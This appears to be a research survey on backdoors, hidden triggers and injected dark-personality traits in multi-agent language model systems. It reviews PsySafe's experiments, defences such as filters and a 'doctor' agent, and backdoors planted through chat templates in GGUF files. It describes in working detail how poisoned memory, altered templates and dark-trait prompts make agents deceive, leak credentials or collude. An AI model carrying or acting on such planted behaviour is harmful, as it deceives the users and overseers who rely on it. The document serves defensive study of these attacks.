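# Hidden triggers and injected traits in multi-agent language model systems

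## Agents, roles, topologies and backdoors

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result. In a multi-agent system, several of these agents work on one task and exchange messages. Developers use such systems to write software or research a question on the web, for example. An attacker who gains control of one agent can give it a goal or disposition that stays hidden in ordinary use and takes effect only under a certain condition. The other agents will usually treat its messages as normal input. Most of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from older research on backdoors in single models, and it does not always fit multi-agent systems well.

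### One task, three agents, two rounds

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, by Yang, Bi and colleagues, describes an agent as a loop of thought, action and observation. In its example, a shopping agent's user wants black sneakers in size 10 for under 170 dollars. The model writes a thought (a search on Amazon would help), takes an action (the search) and gets back an observation (a list of shoes with sizes and prices). The model reads this list along with the earlier text before writing its next thought, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer. The AI company Anthropic has a shorter definition, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval: models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

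*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a base model, a role, a memory and a set of tools. The role prompt is the standing text that defines the agent's identity and job. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier steps or tasks, which may be a short summary or a large searchable store. Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as a web search, a document parser or a command line.

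Suppose a user asks a team of three agents for a program that adds up a shop's orders by customer. Role prompts tell the planner to split tasks into steps, the coder to write and run code, and the reviewer to look for errors. In the first round, the planner sends the coder four steps. The coder writes the program, tests it on a sample file and passes it to the reviewer, which notices that the program counts refunds as sales. In the second round, the planner receives this objection and adds a step for refunds, the coder changes the program, and the reviewer has no further objections.

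The system now has to turn several outputs into one answer, using a rule called the final aggregation. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists majority voting, a decision by one designated agent, and the output of whichever agent ran last. Voting makes little sense among three agents with different jobs, so here the system would probably return the coder's latest program once the reviewer approves it. The rule also affects how much an attacker can do with one poisoned agent, meaning an agent whose model, prompt or tools the attacker has altered. A poisoned agent that runs last can set the answer by itself if the system returns the last output, but in a five-agent majority vote it has only one vote and must sway other agents through its messages.

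### Topology as a directed graph

The topology specifies which agents can send messages to which others. Researchers usually write it as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of agents and $E$ is a set of ordered pairs. If $(u, v)$ is in $E$, agent $v$ receives what agent $u$ sends, though some authors reverse the order. For the team above, $E$ contains (planner, coder), (coder, reviewer) and (reviewer, planner). The planner receives nothing directly from the coder, so an attacker who controls the reviewer controls everything the planner learns about the code.

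Five agents, A to E, can form each of the standard shapes. The links below carry messages both ways, as in the experiments in *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025).

| Form | Links | Number of links | Longest route between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 4 | 4 steps |
| Star | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E | 4 | 2 steps |
| Tree | A–B, A–C, B–D, B–E | 4 | 3 steps |
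| Ring | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A | 5 | 2 steps |
| Fully connected | every pair | 10 | 1 step |

Some working systems have these shapes. *Cut the Crap* (2024) gives MetaGPT, a framework for software projects, as an example of a chain, in which a product manager agent passes work to an architect, then an engineer, then a quality tester. Anthropic's research system is roughly a star, with a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. Papers sometimes label the same framework differently. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the framework AutoGen a tree, while *ST-EVO* (2026) lists it under both stars and general graphs.

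How fast a message travels depends on the network's shape and on what counts as a round. In the model Liu and colleagues use, all agents update at once. Each reads the task, its own memory and last response, and its neighbours' responses from the previous round, so a message moves at most one link per round. A message from A takes four rounds to reach E in the chain and one round in the fully connected group. Zhou and colleagues run the agents in sequence, and each reads what earlier agents wrote in the same round, so a message can pass down the whole chain in one round. A claim that an attack spreads "within two rounds" is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme the experimenters used.

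### Backdoors, triggers and traits

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition holds, and the trigger is that condition. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it as a policy with a switch. Slightly simplified, with $s$ for everything that bears on the agent's next move (its input, memory, tools and surroundings) and $a$ for the action:

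$$p(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{malicious}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The trigger, $T$, can be a rare phrase, a combination of ordinary words, a date, the name of a connected tool or something that builds up over several turns. Yang and colleagues show two versions with their shopping agent. In one, the word "sneakers" in the user's request makes the agent search only for Adidas. In the other, the trigger is the appearance of Adidas shoes in the search results. The agent searches normally but buys those shoes even when a different pair is the better choice. A customer can set off either trigger without meaning to. In a multi-agent system, the trigger condition may also depend on what other agents do. In *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026) build a condition that no single message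 can satisfy.

The literature often runs together three things that a tester has to treat differently.

An injected trait is a general disposition, such as deceitfulness, and an attacker can leave it always on, with no trigger. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacking agent's role prompt makes it seek private information throughout, on the pretext that the task requires it. The model often refused when openly instructed to steal. The first experiments on injected traits in multi-agent systems similarly used role prompts with dark personality traits written into them.

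A triggered trait is a disposition that stays inactive until a cue appears. For example, a reviewer agent might check code carefully until a task concerns payments, and from then on mislead the other agents in whatever way the situation allows, such as letting a bug through or inventing a test result. The attacker does not choose the specific harmful act in advance. The best-known related examples are sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave differently when a cue appears in their context.

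A triggered action is a single fixed action. In the experiments in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a certain comment in a piece of code makes a programming agent send a credentials file to an outside server. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an early example, fine-tuned tool-using agents on poisoned data so that a trigger in the user's command or in a web page set off a harmful operation. The agents performed it in at least 85% of triggered cases and in none of the clean ones.

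A tester can look for a triggered action by searching the logs for the forbidden command. A trait such as deceitfulness leaves no fixed string to search for, so a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether a message shows it, and the judge's mistakes add errors to the result.

Further training on harmless tasks makes a backdoor much less reliable, but it helps far less when the attacker has prepared the model for it. Zhan and colleagues tested three models whose backdoors worked every time at first. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks cut the success rate to between 7% and 20%, and a later stage of reinforcement learning left it about the same. When the attacker prepared one of the models beforehand, 74% of attacks still worked after the same fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the preparation.

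### Three measures

Suppose a poisoned coder is tested in 200 runs, 100 with the trigger and 100 without. It does what the attacker wanted in 80 of the runs with the trigger, so the attack success rate is 80%. It also misbehaves in 2 of the runs without the trigger, so the false trigger rate is 2%. If a detector examines 50 harmless agents and flags 3 of them, its false-alarm rate is 6%.

The attack success rate and the false trigger rate measure the backdoor. An attacker wants a false trigger rate near zero, because routine testing would expose an agent that misbehaves without its trigger. An always-on trait scores about the same on both measures because it doesn't depend on the trigger. The false-alarm rate measures the detector, and it matters to the defender. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of agents. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless agent 6% of the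 time, and the errors are independent, a clean five-agent system has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.94^5$).

Published figures need some interpretation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports attack success above 94% in every configuration and activation on 0.1% to 1.2% of ordinary queries. It calls the second figure a "false positive rate", a term that work on detectors uses for false alarms. Papers also differ in what they count as untriggered. Zhan and colleagues use clean copies of the same tasks, whereas Xiao and colleagues use cases with some, but not enough, of the required evidence, which is a harder test of whether the backdoor stays inactive. Sample sizes are also small. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers in 100 clean cases, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

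Measuring attack success in a multi-agent system also requires deciding which agents to count. Xiao and colleagues measure attack success only on the poisoned agents and separately track how often benign agents produce the attacker's output. An attack can score close to 100% on the first measure while the group still returns the right answer.

### Where a trigger or trait gets in

Matsuoka goes through the places where dormant behaviour can enter a system built on agents. Six matter most when several agents work together:

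- The model's weights. An attacker poisons the training data, fine-tunes the model or passes off an altered copy as the original. The change travels with the model and survives when a user clears the conversation.
- The role prompt. Whoever can edit an agent's startup or identity files can add a standing instruction, which normally comes back with every restart.
- The chat template, a small program shipped with a model that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Changing it leaves the weights exactly as they were, so a check of the weights alone finds nothing.
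- Memory. A false record lasts as long as the store keeps it, and a shared store can pass it to other agents. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), one attack gets malicious records into an agent's memory through ordinary interaction, without write access.
- Tool output, such as a web page, an email or a file that the agent opens.
- Messages from other agents.

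Tool output and messages normally disappear when the conversation ends, so they are suited to carrying a trigger or a one-off injection of a bad instruction. They have a lasting effect only if an agent copies them into its memory or settings. This makes a two-step attack possible, in which one harmless-looking message stores a conditional rule and another, perhaps months later, activates it. This is why Matsuoka stresses that the implant and the trigger are different objects. Neither deleting the email that set off an attack nor replacing the model removes the stored rule. OWASP (2025), which publishes lists of software security risks, includes both memory poisoning and insecure messages between agents in its list of ten risks for agents.

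### From entry to effect inside one agent

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these routes under common conditions. It divides an agent's work into three stages: planning, memory (retrieving stored material) and tool use. Each stage produces text (a plan, a retrieved document or a tool's reply) that the agent adds to the context for the next step. This lets a trigger persist. A poisoned record retrieved at step two is still in the context at step five, and by then it may have shaped the plan and the choice of tools.

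They took seven known attacks, altered one stage at a time and left the others alone. The tasks were question answering, coding, web use and simulated driving. These are the average percentages by model family and by the stage under attack:

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58 | 77.97 | 60.28 |
| Claude | 10.43 | 54.82 | 23.07 |
| Gemini | 39.49 | 75.39 | 48.98 |
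| Qwen | 35.41 | 55.45 | 54.45 |
| DeepSeek | 27.84 | 38.91 | 42.20 |

Feng and colleagues introduce the GPT figures as the share of attacks in which the trigger persisted, but in their results they report the same numbers as average attack success rates. They therefore counted how often the attacker's behaviour occurred in triggered runs, not how often the trigger could be traced from one step to the next.

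Memory was the most exposed stage in every model family except DeepSeek, which fits the explanation about accumulating context. The exact figures are less reliable. For the GPT models, the planning average rests on a single attack, and the tools average combines one attack that succeeded about 88% of the time with another that succeeded about 33% of the time. The averages also exclude the web tasks, where results varied widely. No attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 9% of the time, while five of the six against Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 86% of the time.

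The more worrying result is that an attack can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. One memory attack on a Qwen model succeeded in 88% of triggered coding runs. In those runs the model still solved 76% of its tasks, compared with 78% for a clean agent, so someone who checked only whether the code worked would have noticed almost nothing.

All of these agents worked alone. In a team, each agent's context also accumulates messages from the others, so a poisoned record in the planner's memory can reach the coder even if nobody has tampered with the coder's own memory or tools.

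## Dark personality traits written into agents' prompts

In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the first experiments on injected traits in multi-agent systems. They added a description of a bad character to agents' instructions, gave the agents ordinary tasks and counted how often the agents produced something dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues ran most of the experiments on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest on other models of that period, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Their percentages describe how those older models behaved and may not hold for current systems.

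### The attack text and its two entry points

In the main part of the attack text, Zhang and colleagues describe a character whose personality is the reverse of six moral dimensions from psychology (care for others, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, purity and liberty). In a second part, which they call the inducement instruction, they tell the agent to answer as that character. When the task is a harmful request, they add an invented conversation to hide the request's purpose.

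This text can enter through the user's input or the role prompt. The route matters because the user's message may reach some agents only after another agent has reworked it, while each agent rereads its own role prompt at every turn. Zhang and colleagues tried each route alone and both together. They also tried inserting the text again after every agent's turn.

They tested four frameworks:

- Camel has three agents. A task specifier turns the user's request into a concrete task, an "AI user" gives instructions for it, and an "AI assistant" carries them out. The last two do not read the user's message directly.
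- AutoGen ran as a group chat between a planner and an assistant, both of which read the user's message.
- MetaGPT ran as its usual chain of software roles, with five agents. Zhang and colleagues judged only the first three, by the documents they wrote.
- AutoGPT contributed two agents from its pipeline. One defines roles and goals, and the other plans, reflects and acts.

The tasks were 200 harmless ones, half of them about code, and 659 harmful requests in 13 categories such as malware and fraud.

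### Process danger and joint danger

A language model judged each agent's contribution as dangerous (1) or safe (0). Let $f_{p,r,i}$ be the mark for agent $i$ on task $p$ in round $r$, with $N$ agents and a task set $P$. The process danger rate (PDR) and joint danger rate (JDR) for a round are then

$$\text{PDR}(r) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \max_{i} f_{p,r,i} \qquad\qquad \text{JDR}(r) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \prod_{i=1}^{N} f_{p,r,i}$$

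Process danger is the share of tasks in which any agent acts dangerously, and joint danger is the share in which all agents do so in the same round. In one AutoGen example, the task is to build a platform where historians can share animations. The planner proposes a site that falsely claims to protect its users' privacy, and the assistant refuses to help. This run counts toward process danger but not joint danger. The dangerous acts were mostly written text, since the judge read plans, answers and design documents.

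These are the percentages without an attack and with the attack through both entry points. Joint danger is for the first round.

| Framework (agents judged) | Safe tasks: process danger | Safe tasks: joint danger | Harmful requests: process danger | Harmful requests: joint danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel (3) | 5.6 → 98.0 | 0.0 → 40.3 | 16.0 → 96.8 | 0.3 → 32.3 |
| AutoGen (2) | 2.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 51.0 | 31.2 → 97.7 | 2.5 → 13.6 |
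| MetaGPT (3) | 0.0 → 57.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 14.7 → 80.8 | 2.3 → 33.4 |
| AutoGPT (2) | 0.0 → 94.9 | 0.0 → 66.8 | 3.6 → 95.3 | 0.2 → 73.6 |

The AutoGen row has the starkest change. On harmless tasks, process danger rose from 2.0% to 100%, meaning that at least one agent contributed something dangerous in every task. Both agents were dangerous in the first round of 51.0% of these tasks, up from none.

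Comparisons between the frameworks are less reliable. Joint danger becomes less likely as the team grows. If each agent independently acted dangerously on 70% of tasks, the joint rate would be 49% for two agents and 34% for three. Camel and AutoGen also ran for three rounds, while the other two ran for one. Zhang and colleagues define process danger per round but report one figure per experiment, so it is unclear whether the longer conversations had more chances to count as dangerous. They attribute MetaGPT's low rates on safe tasks to the fact that its agents reason before they act. That may be right, but they did not test it by removing the reasoning step. MetaGPT's agents also fill in fixed document headings, which could limit how much a personality affects their output.

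The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same model that played the agents. One human evaluator reread a sample of attacked runs and put first-round joint danger on safe tasks at 55.0%, against the judge's 50.0%. Both put process danger at 100%. This agreement supports the totals, but we can't infer from it how often the judge would call a clean run dangerous, because the evaluator saw only attacked runs.

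### Did the other agents follow a bad one?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites process danger rates of 98% to 100% as proof that unattacked agents follow a compromised one. The process danger rate cannot prove this, since a single agent can raise it to 100%. Joint danger is better evidence, but in AutoGen both agents receive the attack in the user's message, so neither is unattacked.

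Camel offers a cleaner test of whether a dangerous agent sways the others. When Zhang and colleagues used only the user's input, the attack text went to the task specifier, and the other two agents saw its effects only indirectly. The first agent was thoroughly corrupted, with process danger on safe tasks at 94.9%, but all three agents were dangerous together in only 2.0% of first rounds. When the attack also used the role prompts, that rate rose to 40.3%. So the high joint rates in these experiments probably came more from attack text reaching several agents directly than from agents persuading one another.

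### What makes the trait take hold

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the text at a time to find out which part caused the dangerous behavior. They used AutoGen and a smaller set of 60 safe tasks and 65 harmful requests. The complete text produced process danger on 100% of the safe tasks and first-round joint danger on 50.0%.

Without the personality description, process danger fell to 3.3% (two tasks out of 60), so the instruction to adopt the traits had little effect on its own. Without the instruction, process danger stayed at 85.0%, but first-round joint danger fell to 1.6% (one task). The description alone was therefore enough to make at least one agent misbehave in most tasks, but the instruction was needed to get both to do so at once.

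An injected trait produces process danger even on safe tasks, unlike an ordinary jailbreak, which is text that tries to get a model to ignore its safety training. A popular jailbreak prompt produced process danger on 40.0% of harmful requests and on none of the safe tasks, because it only gets a model to answer harmful requests. The invented conversation mattered less than the trait. Removing it lowered process danger on harmful requests from 98.4% to 92.3%, although joint danger fell from 38.4% to 16.9%.

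The inducement instruction is in the same text as the traits and is present from the first turn, so the traits are always on. The instruction is therefore not a trigger, and the attack is not a full backdoor. By contrast, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model whose dark-trait scores stay low until a particular invented word appears in its system prompt.

When each route was used alone, attacking the user's input produced more first-round joint danger than attacking the role prompt. The rates were 38.3% against 16.6% on safe tasks and 13.1% against 4.6% on harmful requests. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' statement that attacking the role prompt penetrates a team better and raises joint danger significantly. The role prompt attack did produce more process danger on harmful requests (90.7% against 73.6%). By the third round it also produced more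 joint danger, with 21.6% against 15.0% on safe tasks and 3.1% against 2.6% on harmful requests. Using both routes together produced more first-round joint danger than either alone, at 50.0% on safe tasks and 38.4% on harmful requests.

These samples are small, and the results depend on the choice of tasks. The same attack on the same framework gave 38.4% joint danger on the 65 harmful requests and 13.6% on the full 659. Some of the gap may arise because the small set weights all 13 categories equally, while the full set has a larger share of requests about malware and illegal activity.

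### Why joint danger falls in later rounds

In Camel and AutoGen, joint danger usually declined as the conversation went on. Under the combined attack, AutoGen's rate on safe tasks fell from 51.0% to 43.8% to 41.3%. On harmful requests with the attack only in the user's input, it fell from 25.5% to 4.7% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues call this self-reflection and attribute it to dangerous text building up in the agents' memory until it sets off the model's safety training. If so, the accumulating context that helped the attacker in the single-agent experiments can also help the defender.

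One variant of their experiment supports their view. When they repeated the attack text after every turn on harmful requests, joint danger fell from 44.6% to 3.1%, much more steeply than without the repetition, and the agents refused more often.

On safe tasks, though, the same repetition kept joint danger high, at 71.6% in the first round and 73.3% in the third. This fits better with the explanation that the user's message loses influence as newer text follows it, unless someone sends it again. The results for the role prompt alone are consistent with this, since an agent rereads its role prompt each time and joint danger on safe tasks did not decline (16.6%, 15.0%, 21.6%). Both mechanisms are probably at work, with safety training mattering more when the request is openly harmful.

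The measure also exaggerates the recovery, because the team's joint danger falls to zero when one agent starts refusing, even if its partner continues to behave dangerously. Some models do not recover at all. With Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, joint danger on safe tasks rose from 76.6% in the first round to 90.0% in the third.

### A questionnaire for agents

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an agent's answers about itself would reveal its dark traits. They adapted the "Dirty Dozen", a 12-item psychological test of the dark triad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others), psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse) and narcissism. The agent responds to each statement with "not me" for 1 point, "describes me somewhat" for 5 or "definitely me" for 9, so totals run from 12 to 108. Teams that had not been attacked averaged between 26 and 37, while AutoGen under the combined attack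 averaged about 80.

They claim that higher scores go with dangerous behaviour. Across the four frameworks they measured this with the point-biserial correlation, which relates a score to a yes-or-no outcome:

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{danger}} - \bar{x}_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{danger}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{safe}}$ are the mean scores for dangerous and safe behaviour, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $q$ is the share of cases in which the behaviour was dangerous. The result was 0.41, a moderate association. Squaring it suggests that the score accounts for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. The association varied by framework. The scores for safe and dangerous behaviour separated clearly in AutoGPT but overlapped heavily in MetaGPT.

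In some individual results, either process danger or the mean score rose sharply without a similar rise in the other. When Zhang and colleagues attacked AutoGen through the user's input with harmful requests, process danger rose from 31.2% to 76.9%, but the mean score rose only from 31.1 to 32.1. When they attacked MetaGPT through the user's input on safe tasks, the score rose from 33.6 to 60.1, but process danger reached only 2.6%.

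The claim does worst across different models. These are the results for ten models in AutoGen on the 60 safe tasks, under the combined attack:

| Model | Mean score | Process danger (%) | Joint danger, round 1 (%) | Joint danger, round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 107.4 | 98.3 | 76.6 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 103.3 | 63.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| InternLM-20b | 100.6 | 78.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.0 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
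| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.4 | 95.0 | 41.7 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 53.0 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 1.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 99 and its two agents were never dangerous together. Vicuna-13b scored 107 and they were dangerous together in 77% to 90% of tasks, depending on the round. The two versions of GPT-4 are less than a point apart on the questionnaire and more than 60 points apart on first-round joint danger. Ranking the ten models by score and then by danger gives a rank correlation of about 0.1 for either process danger or first-round joint danger, which is close to no relationship. (Claude 2 needed an extra jailbreak before it would play along, so its row is not quite comparable.)

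Scores probably predict behaviour within a system because the attack affects both. A text that tells an agent to be deceitful makes it more likely to tick "I use deceit" and more likely to deceive, so runs where the text has a strong effect are high on both. Scores fail to predict behaviour between models, perhaps because they mostly measure how readily a model describes itself in the words it has just read, which it can do while its safety training still blocks the behaviour.

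Later research on models' self-descriptions makes the between-model failure less surprising. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire for language models and compared their answers with 2,500 samples of their behaviour, rated by 151 people. The average correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), however, reports a link between self-reports and behaviour about as strong as the one between people's intentions and their actions, provided that the questions are fine-grained and the model answers them in the same session as the task. When the questions and the task were in separate sessions, the link held for honesty but not for sycophancy. The questionnaire in *PsySafe* tells the agent that its task has changed, which suggests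 that the test took place in the same conversation as the task, the more favourable condition.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) rejects human questionnaires for models because a model's answers shift with the prompt and the order of the items. It uses a test based on concrete social situations instead. Another problem with the questionnaires is that the high scores in these experiments depended on agents that were instructed to deceive but still answered candidly when asked whether they were deceitful. An attacker could easily add an instruction to deny being deceitful.

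### Filters, a police agent and a doctor agent

Zhang and colleagues tested their defences on AutoGen against the combined attack, again with the smaller task set:

| Defence | Safe tasks: process danger | Safe tasks: joint danger, rounds 1 → 3 | Harmful requests: process danger | Harmful requests: joint danger, rounds 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 50.0 → 45.0 | 98.4 | 38.4 → 21.5 |
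| GPT-4 as input filter | 83.3 | 41.6 → 38.3 | 4.6 | 1.5 → 0.0 |
| Llama Guard as input filter | 98.3 | 50.0 → 45.0 | 49.2 | 26.2 → 13.8 |
| Police agent | 100.0 | 41.6 → 15.0 | 98.4 | 38.4 → 4.6 |
| Doctor agent | 21.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 26.2 | 3.0 → 1.5 |

An input filter blocks user messages that look dangerous. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught 95.0% of the attacks that carried a harmful request but only 16.7% of those attached to a harmless task, although both contained the personality description. Its decisions seem to have depended mostly on the request and little on the personality. Adding a short instruction to treat everything as safe cut its detection of harmful requests to 6.2%. Llama Guard, a model built for such screening, caught 49.2% of the attacks with harmful requests and 1.6% of those with harmless tasks. Input filters also can't detect changes to an agent's role prompt, because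 they check only the user's input.

The police agent joins the conversation, checks the other agents' responses and corrects them. It acts only after a dangerous response has been given, so process danger did not change. Joint danger declined faster with the police agent, ending at 15.0% on safe tasks instead of 45.0%. This could be useful in a system that returns the last agent's output, but it would help little if the first dangerous message had already triggered a tool.

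The doctor agent acts before the team starts work. Each agent takes the questionnaire, and if its score is too high, the doctor receives its answers and role prompt. The doctor rewrites the prompt, turning negative traits into positive ones and keeping the job description, and the agent takes the questionnaire again. On safe tasks, this cut process danger from 100% to 21.6% and eliminated joint danger.

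The described procedure does not quite match the results. Zhang and colleagues say that the loop repeats until the score reaches 20, which allows at most two "somewhat" answers if the other ten are "not me". Yet the mean scores after treatment were 44.2 on safe tasks and 41.2 on harmful requests. The paper does not establish why. The loop may have had a limit on attempts, or the agents may have passed the test and then scored higher after reading the attack text in the user's message, which the doctor does not clean.

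With a standard of 20, the doctor would also send the average clean agent for treatment, since AutoGen's agents averaged about 33 on safe tasks with no attack. Zhang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or whether rewritten agents still do their jobs well. They also did not compare the doctor with a version that skips the questionnaire. That comparison would be useful because the role prompt in these experiments openly describes a cruel and treacherous character, and a model that simply read the prompt might well have found it. The questionnaire would help with traits that are not visible in the prompt, but the doctor would then have nothing to rewrite.

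### Tests on newer models

The more recent experiments change both the set-up and the model, so none directly shows what AutoGen's 100% would be today, but they do show that a personality in a prompt still alters behaviour. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), Fitz, Romero and colleagues gave personality descriptions to single models including GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. A prompt for low conscientiousness lowered scores on tests of truthfulness and ethics. In some models, safety scores changed while general knowledge barely did, so a developer who tested only ability could miss the change. Fitz and colleagues suspect that more capable models may be more susceptible because they are better at playing the part.

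In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) put personality descriptions of about 50 words into the system prompts of open models and sent them harmful requests. A psychopathic personality led to unsafe answers in 27.6% of cases with Llama-3.1-8B, 48.2% with Qwen3.5-27B and 53.3% with Gemma-3-27B. Llama's rate without a personality was 3.3%. Low conscientiousness by itself led to unsafe answers about as often, in 35.3% to 47.0% of cases across four models, although "careless and disorganised" does not sound malicious. Two models that reason at length before answering still gave unsafe answers in 21.5% and 23.3% of cases, averaged over the personalities tested.

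They also injected traits by shifting a model's internal activations, without changing the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientious and agreeable personality was the most dangerous under this method, with 81.8% unsafe answers. A doctor agent that reads role prompts would not detect traits injected this way. But the tests used single models answering single questions, so they don't show whether other agents in a team would object or go along.

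Among studies of teams, *TAMAS* (2025) uses the most similar framework. It planted colluding agents in AutoGen and counted the runs in which at least one agent used the attacker's tool. This measure is similar to process danger, except that it requires a real action. When the agents spoke in a fixed order, at least one used the tool in 48% of runs with GPT-4o, 36% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 34% with Qwen3-32B. The planted agents had a shared goal but no injected personality, so these results are evidence about compromised teams in general.

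In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) replaced one of five GPT-4o agents with a malicious agent that had a dark personality, then gave the team harmful medical requests. An evaluator scored the team's answers against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. After one round of discussion, scores had dropped by only 2.6% to 9.6%, depending on how the agents were connected. After three rounds, the scores of a team with a central leader had dropped by 17% to 19%, so longer discussion did not bring the recovery that Zhang and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chen and colleagues also told the malicious agent which tactics to use, such as inventing citations and faking professional agreement, so the drops can't be attributed to the personality alone.

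Their defence still uses a questionnaire but relies on it less. A high score only puts an agent under closer watch, and a supervising agent cuts it off if its messages then contain concrete evidence of misconduct, such as fabricated data. In the one-round tests, this brought the attacked teams' scores back to within 0.9% to 2.6% of an unattacked team's.

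## Chat templates that add hidden instructions

An attacker who edits a role prompt leaves text that anyone with access to the prompt can read. A chat template, which converts the conversation into the model's input, can add instructions to the same part of that input without changing the role prompt. Two research groups published backdoors of this kind in February 2026.

### Before and after the template

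Suppose a reviewer agent has a role prompt and receives one message. The agent software holds these as two separate records, but the model can only read one continuous text. The template joins the records and marks where each begins and ends. In ChatML, a format that OpenAI released, the result looks roughly like this, with the special markers described in words:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Before | Two records: "You review code for errors" (role: system) and "Please check the refund function" (role: user) |
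| After | One text: (start marker) system, You review code for errors (end marker) (start marker) user, Please check the refund function (end marker) (start marker) assistant |

The last marker shows where the model's answer should begin. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, write one such turn as

$$x = b \oplus r \oplus m \oplus e$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, $b$ and $e$ are the start and end markers, $r$ is the role and $m$ is the message. An altered template can produce $b \oplus r \oplus m \oplus h \oplus e$ instead, where $h$ is hidden text. If $r$ is "system", the model reads $h$ as part of its role prompt.

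Hidden text in the system turn has more authority because developers train models to prioritize system instructions over user messages. When Wang and colleagues moved their hidden instruction from the system turn to the user turn on Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded less often on all five tasks. The template also runs after any filter on the user's input, so the filter never checks the added text.

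Many people run open-weight models from GGUF files, which store the weights and the chat template in separate parts of one file. An attacker can rewrite the template with ordinary editing tools and leave the weights untouched, so checking the weights will not reveal the change.

### A template that looks for the trigger

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who takes a legitimate GGUF file, alters its chat template and republishes it on a public site such as Hugging Face. The attacker has no access to the training data or the victim's machines. Such redistribution is normal because model developers usually release only full-size weights, and other people make the compressed versions that most users download.

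The altered template contains a short added condition that checks the user's message for an ordinary phrase of four to six words and, if the phrase is present, adds an instruction to the system turn. Otherwise, the template's output is byte-for-byte identical to the original's, so tests that omit the phrase can't detect the alteration.

The tests covered 18 models from seven families, with and without the trigger and with clean and altered templates. One task used 500 factual questions per condition, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with a clean template and no trigger. Adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed it by about two percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%, with errors such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

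Models varied widely in how closely they followed the hidden instructions. Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of triggered questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly. Within the Llama family, triggered accuracy fell steadily with size, from 19.2% for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, though they did not show that one causes the other.

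In another task, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. The average attack success rate across the 18 models was 91% when the address was plainly visible, 81% when the model had to hide it in a comment or other data, and 68% when the model had to encode it. No model produced the address without the trigger.

A revised version of the paper added tests on tool-using agents, with two benchmarks that measure whether an agent carries out an attacker's action. These are the percentages of runs in which it did, with the altered template in place:

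| Model | AgentDojo: no trigger → trigger | Agent Security Bench: no trigger → trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | at most 0.8 → 60.9 | 3.5 → 83.0 |
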